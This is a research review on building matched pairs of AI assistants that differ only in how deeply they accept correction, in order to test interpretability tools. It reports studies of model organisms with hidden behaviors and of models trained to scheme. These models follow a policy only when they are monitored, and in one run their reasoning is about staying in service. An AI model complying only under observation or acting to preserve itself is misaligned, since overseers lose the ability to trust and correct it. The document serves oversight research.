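In 2025, Minder and colleagues found that adding even one unrelated text for every ten synthetic documents greatly weakened the trace. Szablewski's team used far more unrelated data, one example for every relevant one, and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons of mixed and unmixed OLMo models using activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially with mixing in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. In the cases where the logit lens detected anything, the results showed a moderate tendency towards lower readability in mixed models.

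One probable reason is that the two experiments held different things constant. The 2025 experiment fixed the number of synthetic documents, and the models' belief in the planted claims weakened as the share of web text grew. The 2026 experiment fixed the expression rate, so a mixed model that learned the behavior slowly got more training. The unmixed DPO model for cake was trained on 2,688 examples. Its mixed counterpart was trained on 13,504, of which about 6,750 concerned cake. That is two and a half times as many cake examples, which could have offset the effect of the unrelated data.

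This can't be the whole explanation, because some mixed models reached the target with fewer relevant examples than their unmixed counterparts. The researchers discovered late that about 36% of the dataset that supplied the unrelated chats consisted of duplicates, so the mixed models probably saw some of those chats repeatedly.

This makes the 2025 remedy less reliable for developers building a matched pair, because either assistant could have the more readable trace even if both accept correction equally often.

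### Learning a behavior from another model's answers

The October revision added distillation as a second way of making organisms that are hard to read. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the output of another (the teacher). Here the teacher was one of the organisms and the student started as a clean model of the other type, so OLMo students learned from Gemma teachers and vice versa.

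The teacher first gave one answer to each prompt where its behavior was relevant. The researchers kept all the answers, including those that didn't show the behavior. They then ran SFT on the student with these prompts and answers, training it to predict only the answers. For half of the students, they also mixed in the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts. They chose the learning rate and the stopping point so that the student's expression rate was close to its teacher's and its leakage stayed below 1.5%.

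Activation oracles identified the behavior in students of trained teachers with an average accuracy of 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for the organisms that had learned it directly. Students scored lower on average for every behavior and both base models. How much lower depended on the teacher:

| How the teacher learned the behavior | Oracle accuracy on its students |
|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 4.8% |
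| Post-hoc DPO | 6.0% |
| SDF | 21.7% |
| SFT on demonstrations | 28.9% |

Students of post-hoc DPO teachers were on average even harder to read than the integrated models, and making them required much less compute. An integrated run took about four hours on four Nvidia H100s, while post-hoc training took about half an hour on a single older A100.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that post-hoc organisms may be easy to read partly because the text they train on is unnatural in style. A student never sees this text. It learns the behavior only from its teacher's answers, which otherwise resemble the teacher's answers to other prompts. The differences between teachers could fit this explanation. SFT on demonstrations trains a teacher to imitate the unnatural text, so some of the style may remain in the teacher's answers and reach the student. A DPO teacher learns from the contrast between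 two answers, so it may pick up less of any style they share.

Other results fit this explanation less well. If artificial style makes a model easy to read, training pairs written entirely by a language model should have left the more readable trace in the submarine models, but they left the less readable one. The researchers say they have not worked out which features of the data were responsible. They also made teachers without training, by instructing a clean model, for example, to mention submarines in answers about war. Students of these teachers never saw the instruction or any unnatural training text, yet oracles read them more easily than students of trained teachers. Some of these students showed the behavior on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary answers, so this comparison is not a clean test of the explanation.

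A low score means only that the oracle rarely led to the right description of the behavior. An OLMo model trained on Gemma's answers may well pick up some of Gemma's general style, and a classifier could perhaps recognize the model by that style.

### What this implies for a pair

Suppose a developer trains the shallow and the deep assistant until both accept correction in 80% of test conversations. An activation oracle then identifies the trained behavior with 41% accuracy in the deep assistant and 16% in the shallow one. This gap need not mean that the deep assistant represents deference more fully, because models that behave alike can differ in how readable their trained behavior is. A gap of this size separated organisms with similar expression rates whose known difference was whether they had learned from training data or from another model's answers.

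The variation in readability could still partly reflect depth. Nobody ran depth tests like those of Slocum and colleagues on these organisms, and integrated DPO or distillation may have produced shallower changes than other training methods. The study shows that readability varies widely even when expression rates are matched, but not how much of that variation reflects depth.

The models that followed an instruction in the prompt had oracle scores among the highest in the study. Their weights had not changed, and the behavior would presumably have disappeared without the instruction, so it was about as shallow as a behavior can be. The comparison with trained organisms is not fair, because up to 12.5% of the prompted models' answers to unrelated prompts showed the behavior, which probably made these models easier to read. Still, their high scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that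 a readable change must be a deep one.

Matching a single rate is also a weak form of matching. Two assistants tested with one answer per prompt might both accept correction half the time, even if one always accepts it on half of the prompts and never on the rest, while the other is equally likely to accept or refuse it on every prompt. The cake organisms could repeat any of eight false facts, so of two models with the same rate, one might mostly repeat the false oven temperature and the other the false amount of vanilla. In July, Szablewski and colleagues suspected that their methods instilled the behaviors in ways that still differed beyond the matched rate, and they asked other researchers how to match behavior more rigorously.

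The study has other limits. All its models have about a billion parameters, and the researchers doubt that models of this size could support more sophisticated behaviors. A fixation on submarines is also very different from deception or deference to oversight. Integrated DPO changes only one stage of training, and the researchers expect that a behavior introduced earlier would be even harder to detect. They also matched each behavior at only one rate. Behaviors with higher rates tended to be more readable, but the behaviors also differed in subject, such as submarines and Italian food. Separating the effect of rate from that of subject would require training the same behavior at several rates.

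## June to October 2026: matching on capability and closeness to the original model

Two assistants with the same expression rate can differ in how much of the original model's ability they kept after fine-tuning. If one of them reasons badly or brings up its training data at odd moments, a tool may tell the pair apart by that damage rather than by depth. During 2026, several groups compared organisms with the models they started from, and one group developed a set of scores for closeness to the original that a developer could use to match pairs.

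### Damage that a knowledge test misses

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* appeared in June as an informal note on a research team's first two or three weeks of work. The team tested AuditBench models, models with emergent misalignment, and models trained to play characters such as a poetic or a loving assistant. Besides MMLU, it measured

- how well a model follows precise instructions
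- how often it refuses harmless requests
- its perplexity on a million tokens of web text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text
- the coherence of its preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a method that fits a value to each outcome from the model's choices between pairs of outcomes.

No organism came close to its original model on every measure. Almost all had less coherent preferences than their originals. Most still did well on MMLU, but they were considerably worse at following instructions and worse at predicting web text, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

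The AuditBench model that defers to users is the nearest of these to an assistant that accepts correction. In its 14-billion-parameter Qwen version, the share of responses with properly formed reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. Some reasoning began with junk, such as the Chinese word for law enforcement. When the team forced the model into the right format, it still seemed to reason effectively. One of AuditBench's developers replied in the comments that they had trained the Qwen models in a format without reasoning, which probably explains the fault. The developer added that their main results came from the Llama models. A formatting accident like this could easily distinguish the two models in a matched pair.

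The document-trained Qwen models also revealed their training data, mentioning PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, although no system prompt had brought up either. The team examined 300 of these leaks and judged that 41% had no connection to the prompt. About half of those also stated the model's hidden behavior as a documented fact, which extrapolates to roughly 3% of all completions. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, the flattering model cited PRISM-4's tendency to praise people. A leakage check that counts only answers showing the behavior would miss answers like this one, which only describe it.

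Another commenter thought most of the evidence was weak, because perplexity on web text is a poor measure of a chat model, the losses on MMLU were small, and a model trained to be poetic can't be expected to follow precise instructions as well as before. The last point matters for corrigibility, because stopping when told to is a form of instruction-following. A developer who matched two assistants on instruction-following might remove part of the difference in depth along with the damage.

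### Twenty answers to one question

An expression rate based on one answer per prompt cannot show whether a model would give the same answer again. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked each model the same question 20 times. They wrote 175 short questions about which a sensible respondent should not waver, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. A language model then sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If a share p_k of the answers falls into group k, the spread is

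H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

and e^H is the effective number of positions. Suppose an assistant accepts a correction in 10 of 20 answers and refuses it in the other 10. Then H is 0.69 and e^H is 2. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0 and e^H is 1. An assistant that is undecided on every prompt would therefore average two positions and a consistent one a single position, even if both accept correction half the time.

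Sixteen released models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average spread of 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 positions. Narrowly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 had spreads 0.10 to 0.85 higher. The version trained to write insecure code had a spread of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions, and gave five incompatible identities when asked to describe itself. The comparison may make the released models look more consistent than they generally are, because the researchers chose questions on which companies already train their models to be consistent.

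Lost ability could explain some of this inconsistency. The insecure-code model scored 78% on school mathematics problems, compared with 94% for the original. But a model trained on facts that match Hitler's biography kept its full score and still gave contradictory answers. Earlier work had reported that this model adopts Hitler as a persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?". The model seems to bring up Hitler whenever identity is mentioned. Asking only about the model itself could make this fairly shallow change look deep.

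Such damage isn't inevitable. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to withhold some of the software vulnerabilities it finds. It did about as well as the original model on four standard tests, and both scored 90% on instruction-following. Each test had only 100 to 164 questions, so they could have missed a loss of a few points.

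### Five criteria and their scores

In October, Wang and colleagues proposed checking every organism on five criteria:

- Behavior: how often the model shows the trained behavior when it should, and how often it does so when the trigger is absent.
- Knowledge: its accuracy on MMLU and, for a specialized model, on questions from its field.
- Chat quality: its grade on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions that a language model marks.
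- Natural reasoning text: how well a judge can tell the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems from the original model's. The judge first sees a few labeled examples, and both models must have solved the problem, so a wrong answer can't give either away.
- Natural activations: how few of ADL's Patchscope tokens are relevant to the fine-tuning.

The last four become scores on which 1 means indistinguishable from the original model. With A for accuracy, S for the chat grade and a subscript 0 for the original model, they are

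knowledge = min(A / A₀, 1)

chat quality = min(S / S₀, 1)

reasoning text = min(2(1 − d_text), 1)

activations = 1 − d_act,

where d_text is the judge's accuracy and d_act is the share of relevant tokens. A judge that guesses is right half the time, so the factor of 2 gives a perfectly natural model a score of 1.

Pando is a published suite of 2-billion-parameter Gemma models that recommend for or against buying a car according to a hidden rule. For example, the judge recognized the reasoning of its simplest models 77.5% of the time, by the way they write out arithmetic, so their reasoning score is 2 × (1 − 0.775) = 0.45. They score 0.98 on knowledge, 0.90 on chat quality and 0.98 on activations. They retain nearly all of the original model's knowledge, and ADL detects almost no topic in them.

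The scores measure each model's distance from the original, not the difference between the two models in a pair. Two models can be equally far from the original in different directions. When Wang and colleagues mixed one set of chats into the training data, the model wrote its mathematics in bulleted lists, while another set made its reasoning unusually terse. Both models became less natural, but they were easy to tell apart. Capping the scores at 1 can also hide a difference. In the *Lottery* study, the original model scored 38.6% on MMLU, one submarine model scored 42.8%, and another scored 38.4%. The two submarine models' knowledge scores are 1 and 0.995, respectively.

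An activation score also covers only the conditions tested, here the middle layer and the first five tokens of web pages. The submarine model trained with unmixed post-hoc DPO had no relevant tokens there and scored 1. On ordinary chats, however, Szablewski and colleagues measured a logit-lens share of 20.8% for submarine-related words at its last layer. They subtracted an earlier checkpoint, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who matched two assistants on the activation score could leave a large difference in their traces.

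### Are damaged models harder to read?

Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the Pando models with DPO, keeping each model's hidden rule. The average reasoning score rose from 0.47 to about 0.88, and chat quality and knowledge also improved. They then tried nine methods for discovering the rules, most of which gave a language model ten of a Pando model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool.

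With the logit lens, rules tended to become easier to discover in the models whose knowledge and chat quality had improved most. Changes in the four scores explained about a quarter of the variation in the logit lens's improvement. Only one of the other eight methods showed a significant relationship, and that result depended on individual organisms.

The researchers also compared the original Pando models with one another. At first they found that the rules of more capable models were easier to discover with nearly every method, including one that used only ten correct yes-or-no decisions and never looked inside the model. A model's MMLU score cannot affect what someone learns from the same ten correct decisions, so something else had to be responsible.

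The difficulty of the rule explained the correlations. Some rules that look complicated reduce to a single condition, such as buying only used cars. A simple rule is easier to discover, and learning it does less damage to the model. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, the correlations disappeared. The same problem could affect a pair of assistants if the deep disposition is harder to learn than the shallow one, because the assistants would then differ in capability as well as depth.

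Wang and colleagues next scored 19 of the OLMo organisms from the *Lottery* study. When applied to a model's own activations, the logit lens tended to give relevant words higher probability in organisms with higher MMLU scores. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean the two measures ranked the organisms identically. The correlation was 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for natural reasoning text.

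The 0.76 correlation with MMLU has a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.92, and it was only 0.16 when the lens was applied to activation differences instead. Activation oracles showed no clear relationship in either setting. Most of the 0.76 also reflects a difference between training methods, so capability may have had no effect of its own. A random DPO model had a higher MMLU score than a random SFT or document-trained model 90% of the time and more readable activations 96% of the time, after adjustment for the behavior.

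### Three medical biases, opposite signs

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The training set for each bias had 1,500 cases with the patient trait that triggers it and 500 without. Training taught the model only which option to choose, so any reasoning it wrote out came from the original model.

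The bias had to appear in at least 60% of triggered cases (75% for the gender bias) and stay below a limit in the others. For the 163 organisms that passed, the researchers measured readability as how many of the words produced by the Jacobian lens were relevant to the bias. Models with better chat quality were somewhat more readable if they had the race bias (correlation 0.29), but less readable if they had the gender bias (−0.40) or the age bias (−0.49). The correlation between readability and accuracy on medical questions also changed direction, from 0.49 for race to −0.33 for age, though the age correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

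The researchers report 90 correlations between the scores and measures of how easily someone could discover the bias. Nine survived the correction, and none of those involved either of the two naturalness scores. This isn't surprising for activations, because nearly every model scored close to 1.

Suppose the deep assistant scores five points higher on MMLU than the shallow one, and a lens detects more words about deference in it. The *Lottery* result suggests that its greater capability might explain the extra words. The gender and age results suggest that greater capability could instead have made such words harder to find. A researcher therefore cannot subtract an expected effect of the capability gap and attribute the rest to depth, and would have to match the assistants on capability before comparing them.

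Nobody has shown that capability itself affects how easily a trained behavior can be read. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Retraining the Pando models with DPO changed their capability, but it also changed the training objective and altered the weights in many other ways. A direct test would be to reduce a model's general ability without altering the trained behavior, then check whether the behavior became easier or harder to read.

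### DPO, SFT and the missing explanation

DPO preserved more of the original medical model than SFT did, especially its accuracy on ordinary medical questions. On the 0 to 1 scale, DPO models kept 0.13 more of that accuracy for the age bias, 0.10 more for race and 0.17 more for gender. Training one assistant with SFT and the other with DPO would therefore probably also create a capability gap.

DPO's built-in limit on drift may be part of the reason, but it doesn't seem to be all of it. To test this, the researchers added a KL penalty to SFT, which made the bias easier to install but changed medical accuracy by at most 0.015. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because most groups had only one to three successful models and the researchers tested only one penalty strength.

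The DPO in this comparison also included a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, much as SFT does. The researchers added it because DPO alone usually failed to install the age and race biases, and aggressive settings left models that repeated one token or stopped after a few words. With the added term, the average rate of age-biased answers rose from 17% to 63%.

### Moving part of the way back

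Merging is a way to reduce damage after training. It averages the weights of the original model and the fine-tuned one:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW_target.

This gives the original model at q = 0 and the fine-tuned model at q = 1. With LoRA, W_target is W₀ + BA, so the formula becomes W₀ + qBA, and merging only requires multiplying the trained part, BA, by q.

Before merging, one age-bias model gave the biased answer in 72% of triggered cases. At q = 0.8 the rate was about the same, and at q = 0.6 it fell below the required 60%. As q decreased, the medical accuracy score rose from 0.82 to 0.97 and the reasoning score from 0.91 to 1. Lowering q to 0.6 barely reduced the race and gender biases, but there was also little damage left to repair. On average, merged models had the best combined scores for all three biases, though the gain over plain DPO was only 0.003 to 0.012.

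An invented example shows why behavior can hold steady and then drop. Suppose the original model prefers the ordinary answer by 3 points, on the scale where a lead of m gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m), and the fine-tuned model prefers the trained answer by 5. If merging moves the lead in proportion to q, the trained answer leads by 3.4 at q = 0.8. Its probability falls only from 99% to 97%, which a test with 50 cases would be unlikely to detect. If a user then argues against the trained answer and reduces both models' leads by 4, the fine-tuned model still gives that answer 73% of the time, but the merged model does so only 35% of the time. Merging could therefore make an assistant's disposition shallower while its expression rate barely changes. Wang and colleagues did not test whether merged models hold up under pressure.

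Merging may also do little to make a trace less readable. If merging scales the trained change by q, the activation difference should become shorter but keep roughly the same direction, and ADL rescales that difference before passing it to Patchscope. The medical models can't be used to test this, because they had almost no trace for ADL to find before merging.

### Three verdicts on mixing

By October 2026 there were three different results on whether mixing helps.

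| Study | Data added | Held constant | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, 2025 | Web text, up to 2:1 | Number of synthetic documents | Training topic in activation differences on web text | Much weaker trace |
| Szablewski and colleagues, July 2026 | Chats, 1:1 | Expression rate | Activation oracles on unrelated prompts | No consistent effect |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | Chats, 1:1 | Minimum expression rate | Style of reasoning on mathematics | Less natural in all six comparisons |

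In the medical suite, mixing lowered the reasoning score by between 0.03 and 0.16. The judge could recognize habits from the added chats, such as bulleted lists, which appeared in 11.1% of reasoning texts, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Models trained on the chats alone had similarly low scores, which suggests that the chats caused the drop. Mixing could not noticeably improve the activation scores, which were already at least 0.989 without it, and Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing unless there is another reason to do it. Medical accuracy was sometimes such a reason, since it was higher with mixing in four of the six comparisons.

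The 2025 and October results disagree mostly because they use different measures. The same training run can remove a model's focus on cake and make it use more bulleted lists. Both measures are available for the rescored *Lottery* organisms, so they can be compared on the same models. Four of the eight unmixed models had more than 1% relevant tokens, and the mixed counterparts of three of those four had almost none. In seven of the eight pairs, the judge recognized the mixed model's reasoning more often than the unmixed model's, although many of these differences were within the margin of error.

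In the fourth case, the model trained on cake documents, the share of relevant tokens rose slightly with mixing, from 22.5% to 25.2%. The 2025 remedy had worked best on this kind of training. As with the misaligned models of 2025, the mismatch between the added chats and ADL's web text may be partly responsible. But chats removed the trace from the model trained on Italian food documents, so the type of text can't explain the result on its own. Differences in the amount of training may also have contributed.

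Mixing in web text also damages the models. Pando includes versions with web text mixed in, and the judge recognized their reasoning 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% for the versions with chats and about 77% for the unmixed models. Web text also reduced chat quality by more than a third, about twice as much as chats did. These figures come from only one model per type of data and level of rule complexity, but they suggest that the 2025 study found no such damage because it did not measure reasoning style or chat quality.

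The training target could explain why the medical models had so little trace to begin with. They learned to produce an answer choice, and the Pando models learned to answer yes or no. Representing medicine or cars in every context would hardly help with either task. This fits the overfitting account, but the training target can't be the only factor, because several DPO models trained on full answers about cake or submarines also had almost no relevant tokens.

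A fourth result, from Graham and colleagues, concerns how much models contradict themselves. Two models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics contradicted themselves more than the original model did. When the researchers mixed an equal number of ordinary examples into the training data, neither model did so any longer. Rewriting the slanted answers in an assistant's tone made no clear difference on the same questions. They ran few trials, but the contradictions seem more likely to come from the narrow subject matter of the training data than from the style of the answers.

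Whether mixing helps therefore depends on which difference a tool might detect. When two assistants are trained on documents about oversight, mixing in unrelated text may hide the subject but also introduce a new style. If both assistants get the same unrelated text, they could share much of that style, and it would then matter little when a tool compares them. If only one gets it, or each gets different text, the style becomes another way to tell them apart.

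## Building a pair that differs only in depth

Giving both assistants the same unrelated text removes one difference between them, and a developer can match the rest of their training in the same way. Both would start from the same original model and go through the same training, except for one change meant to deepen one assistant's deference. No published study appears to have done this for deference to oversight. Researchers have tried some of the steps on other behaviors, but the remaining steps are supported only by argument.

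### The same words in both training sets

An assistant trained on documents and one trained on chats differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of depth. Both assistants in the pair should be trained on chats that the same language model wrote from the same instructions, on the same topics and at the same length. The developer then needs to make the smallest edit to the data that could affect depth.

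One possible method is to change which features of the chats occur together. In every chat, the assistant is partway through a task. Some chats contain a stock phrase such as "stop what you are doing", and in some a person with authority withdraws permission for the task. The phrase can appear without a withdrawal, for instance when the assistant is editing a film script that contains it. The assistant stops if someone with authority has withdrawn permission and otherwise continues.

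| Stock phrase | Permission withdrawn | Assistant | Chats in shallow set | Chats in deep set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Yes | No | Carries on | 0 | 5,000 |
| No | Yes | Stops | 0 | 5,000 |
| No | No | Carries on | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Each set has 20,000 chats. The phrase, a withdrawal and a stop each appear in 10,000 of them. A model that reacts only to the phrase would get every case right in the shallow set but half of them wrong in the deep set.

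A tool could then no longer rely on topic, format, length or how often the phrase occurs. Finer differences would remain, since only the deep set has film scripts that contain the phrase. Putting film scripts and log entries into both sets would reduce these differences, as long as the phrase always appears with a withdrawal in the shallow set.

The design is untested, and the shallow set might not produce a shallow assistant. An assistant that reacts to the phrase would fit that set as well as one that reacts to the withdrawal, which is the underspecification that Cloud and Slocum warned about. The developer would have to test the depth of both assistants after training, using withdrawals in forms that neither set contains.

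There is some precedent for edits this small. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 pairs of training episodes to teach a model what a monitoring file means without teaching it to act on it. In each pair, the model takes the same actions, and the two versions differ only in the file's contents and in one sentence of reasoning that explains them. The pairs show that a developer can write such data, but the researchers did not test whether a one-sentence edit can change depth.

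The two assistants should also share a training objective. Szablewski and colleagues made their SFT demonstrations from the prompt and preferred answer in each DPO pair, so the SFT and DPO variants learned from largely the same text, but their traces still differed a great deal. The objective may not be the only reason, because the unmixed submarine model needed 368 examples with DPO and 1,040 with SFT to reach a similar expression rate.

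### Steps, learning rate and the size of the change

Since the two sets are the same size, both assistants can train for the same number of steps with the same batch size, learning rate and adapter rank. A tool then can't sort them by how much training they received. Szablewski and colleagues couldn't keep training equal because they adjusted the amount to match behavior.

The learning rate needs particular care because it can change how far a trained behavior spreads without changing the behavior on the training cases. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes training a model at three learning rates to believe whatever fact appears in a marked field of its prompt. After 64 steps, the model believed false facts in the field equally often at all three rates. On prompts without the field, the model trained at the lowest rate believed the false facts only as often as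 the original model did, but the models trained at the two higher rates believed them even though nothing in the prompt stated them. A developer who tested only prompts with the field would have missed this difference.

Adapter rank seems to matter less. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues repeated one of their experiments at ranks 8, 16 and 32 and noticed no difference in behavior. They did not compare the models' traces, so using the same rank for both assistants is still sensible.

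Equal steps do not guarantee weight changes of equal size. One can measure the size of the change to a matrix from its singular values, as

‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ σ_i²),

which is also the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The deep set is probably harder to learn, because the easy rule about the phrase doesn't work there. Its examples may go on producing sizable updates after the shallow assistant has mastered its own set. If the deep assistant's weights had moved by 6 units and the shallow one's by 4, a tool that examines weights could tell them apart without any information about depth. None of the studies discussed here matches two models on this quantity.

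### Equal scores, not merely high ones

A harder training set may also reduce a model's abilities more. Suppose the developer requires each assistant to keep at least 90% of the original model's score on a knowledge test. If one keeps 99% and the other 91%, both pass, but a tool can still use the gap to tell them apart, so the two assistants' scores also have to match each other.

A longer test makes it possible to match the two models' accuracy more closely. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Two equally accurate models could easily score 6 points apart, and two models with identical scores could differ in true accuracy by about as much.

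Two models that score alike may still differ in abilities that nobody tested. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also compares its main model with ordinary SDF models, each trained on documents about a single false fact. All of them scored within noise of the original model on general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The researchers then measured how strongly each model predicted "real" or "fictional" after the names of real things, famous fictional things such as Hogwarts, and things the researchers had invented. The main model kept most of the original's ability to tell these apart, while the ordinary SDF models lost some of it. A tool could therefore distinguish the main model from an ordinary SDF model by how they represent fiction, even though their scores on the three standard tests match.

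### Matching behavior, and matching too much

The two assistants should accept correction equally often in the kinds of chat that both sets contain. The organisms in *Lottery* show that such matching is feasible.

A match on one training run may not hold for the next. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained their mixed DPO model for the cake facts with the data in a different order, its expression rate fell from 29.7% to 24.1% in one run and 23.0% in another. A developer who makes many pairs from one recipe therefore has to check each pair on prompts that were not used to tune it.

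The developer should match the two assistants' behavior only on the training cases. Suppose the developer then tests both assistants on withdrawals in unfamiliar forms, such as the administrator's line in the system log, and the deep assistant stops in 85% of these cases and the shallow one in 30%. This 55-point gap is the difference in depth. If the developer tried to close it by training the shallow assistant on log entries until it stopped in 80% of cases, even a perfect tool would have almost nothing left to detect, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the tool doesn't work.

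Epidemiologists call a closely related mistake overmatching. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, a study that compares treated and untreated patients with equal blood pressure will miss most of the benefit.

It isn't always clear which differences between the models belong to depth. Instruction-following, for example, is partly a matter of deference. Similarly, the deep assistant's habit may rest partly on a constant shift in its activations, in which case mixing in unrelated text until the traces measured by ADL are equal could weaken the habit. The developer should therefore repeat the depth tests after every adjustment. An adjustment that removes the gap on those tests has gone too far, even if it equalizes everything else.

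Training the shallow assistant on a depth test to raise its score causes a different problem, because the developer can then no longer trust the test. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the model often mentioned that a fact came from its prompt, which the researchers counted as a failure to believe it. They then used reinforcement learning (RL) to reward the model for acting on a fact without naming the source. Afterwards, the model matched ordinary SDF models on some tests, but the researchers warn that it may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. When questions took the true version of a fact for granted, it held on to the false version slightly less often than before the RL.

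### When depth needs more training

Equal training also has a drawback, because a deep change may need more data or steps than a shallow one, as the experiments with fewer synthetic documents suggest. If the shallow disposition takes 4,000 chats and the deep one takes 40,000, stopping both at 4,000 produces two shallow assistants. Training both on 40,000 gives the shallow assistant ten times as many chats as it needs, which could strengthen its trace.

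The study of facts in the prompt shows how hard it can be to tell what "more training" means. Its main model trained on documents about many false facts, each preceded by the fact it concerned. The researchers then gave it facts in the prompt that it had never trained on, and compared it with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one of those facts. When a user repeatedly contradicted the models, the main model gave up the false fact more often. It had trained on only about 200 to 500 documents per fact, so one might conclude that fewer documents produce a shallower belief.

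The main model trained on 497,460 documents about 1,025 facts. That is about 485 per fact, but nearly 50 times as many documents in total as any ordinary model received. None of its documents covered the facts in the test, which it got from its prompt, whereas the ordinary models had learned their facts during training. The models therefore differ in total training, in training on the relevant fact and in where the fact is stored, so nobody can attribute the weaker belief to one of these alone.

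A smaller experiment in the same study varied the number of documents. The researchers trained a model on 40 false facts and measured how often it acted on new false facts without citing the prompt. Going from one document per fact to 500 raised this share only from 0.21 to 0.32. (The paper's text gives 0.08 for one document, but its table lists that value for the original model.) Another model, trained on 100 facts with 100 documents each, reached about 0.54 with half as many documents in total as the 500-per-fact model. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test facts. It suggests that variety can improve generalization more than quantity, as Slocum and colleagues also found when they compared varied documents with paraphrases. A developer could try to make one assistant deeper by varying its data more while keeping the total fixed.

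If the deep assistant still needs more training, there are three possible remedies, none of which has been tested on a matched pair.

The developer could add filler so that both assistants train on 40,000 chats, with the shallow assistant getting 4,000 about correction and 36,000 about other things. But mixing in other data can weaken a trace, so the assistants' training data would now differ in topic instead of quantity. Filler on the same subject would be better, such as chats in which users ask how factories shut down machinery and the assistant explains without interruption.

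Scaling the trained changes to the same size takes less work. If the deep assistant's weights changed by 6 units and the shallow assistant's by 4, the developer would multiply the deep assistant's change by two thirds. This is the same as the merging procedure, and it could make the disposition easier to argue away before the expression rate falls. Enlarging the shallow assistant's change by half would avoid this, but might amplify any damage to its other abilities.

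Saving several checkpoints from each run seems most informative, because it doesn't require the two amounts of training to be equal. The developer could save both assistants after 4,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 chats, then measure each version's depth and apply the tool to it. If the shallow assistant's depth stayed the same, its score would still rise at each successive checkpoint under a tool that responds to the amount of training, but not under one that measures depth. The test works only if the shallow assistant remains shallow, which extra training may prevent.

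### A control with the same later training

The scheming experiments of Mitrani Hadida and colleagues produced models close to the two assistants, in that they comply equally in training but differently outside it. The researchers first trained the openly available model Kimi K2.6 on 11,298 synthetic documents and 718 example tasks, which taught it to care about helping as many people as possible and to treat rules as a means to that end. They then trained it with RL in three settings where a company policy limits how much it may help. In one, it is a sales agent that must recommend the expensive plan to customers who need only the free one.

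Every RL episode included signs that somebody was monitoring the session. A model that always follows the policy and a model that follows it only when watched therefore earn the same reward. To tell them apart, the researchers measured how much more often a model complied when monitored than when unmonitored. The average gap rose during RL from 0.10 to 0.95 in the sales setting, from 0.01 to 0.61 in a programming task, and from 0.18 to 0.43 in a task about sensitive questions.

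To test whether RL alone could have caused this, the researchers put a control model through the same RL after training it on only 100 example tasks about reading the monitoring file and what oversight can lead to. The control developed no gap in the programming task or the sensitive-questions task. In the sales setting, its four runs had gaps of 0.39, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.06, well below those of the main model. The researchers think these gaps arose because the control was learning to comply in general and had not yet extended this to sessions without a monitor.

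The control makes it unlikely that the later training alone was responsible. But the control never received the documents, which came to about 22 million tokens, so the amount of earlier training remains a possible explanation. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a control trained on an equal volume of neutral data would settle the question. A developer who puts the deep assistant through further safety training should give the shallow one the same training, and match their earlier training too.

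The gap also depended on when training stopped. In the task about sensitive questions, quick checks at the stopping point gave gaps of 0.11, 0.72, 0.39 and 0.44 for the four runs. Later in training, after 18 steps, the gaps had fallen to 0.00, 0.33, 0.00 and 0.06, because the models had also begun to comply when they weren't monitored. More of the same training had made shallow compliance deeper. A developer who gives the shallow assistant extra steps to match the deep one could therefore lose the difference in depth.

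Some of the variation between runs could be useful. When the researchers repeated the sales experiment with a Qwen model, two runs of the same recipe had similar-sized gaps but apparently different motives. In one, 95% to 98% of the compliant reasoning was about staying in service to help future users. In the other, 79% to 81% was about following the policy. A language model assigned these labels, and nobody has yet checked them against human judgments.

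If such differences are real, a developer could train many copies of an assistant on the ambiguous shallow set, changing only the random seed, and then pair copies that turn out to differ in depth. No tool could tell the copies apart by their training recipe, because they all share it. A tool might still tell them apart by how well each one learned the training cases, so the developer would need to match the copies on behavior and capability as before. Nobody appears to have built pairs this way to test an interpretability tool.

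### Sham training and direct comparison

As a control, a developer can train a third copy of the original model for the same number of steps on chats from the same generator that contain no lesson about correction. If a tool rates this copy as more deferential than the original, it is responding to fine-tuning itself. The planted true facts in the probe experiment by Slocum and colleagues served a similar purpose.

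The developer can also train two copies of the shallow assistant with different seeds. Any difference the tool reports between them shows roughly how much its scores vary by chance. A difference between the deep and shallow assistants should be clearly larger than that.

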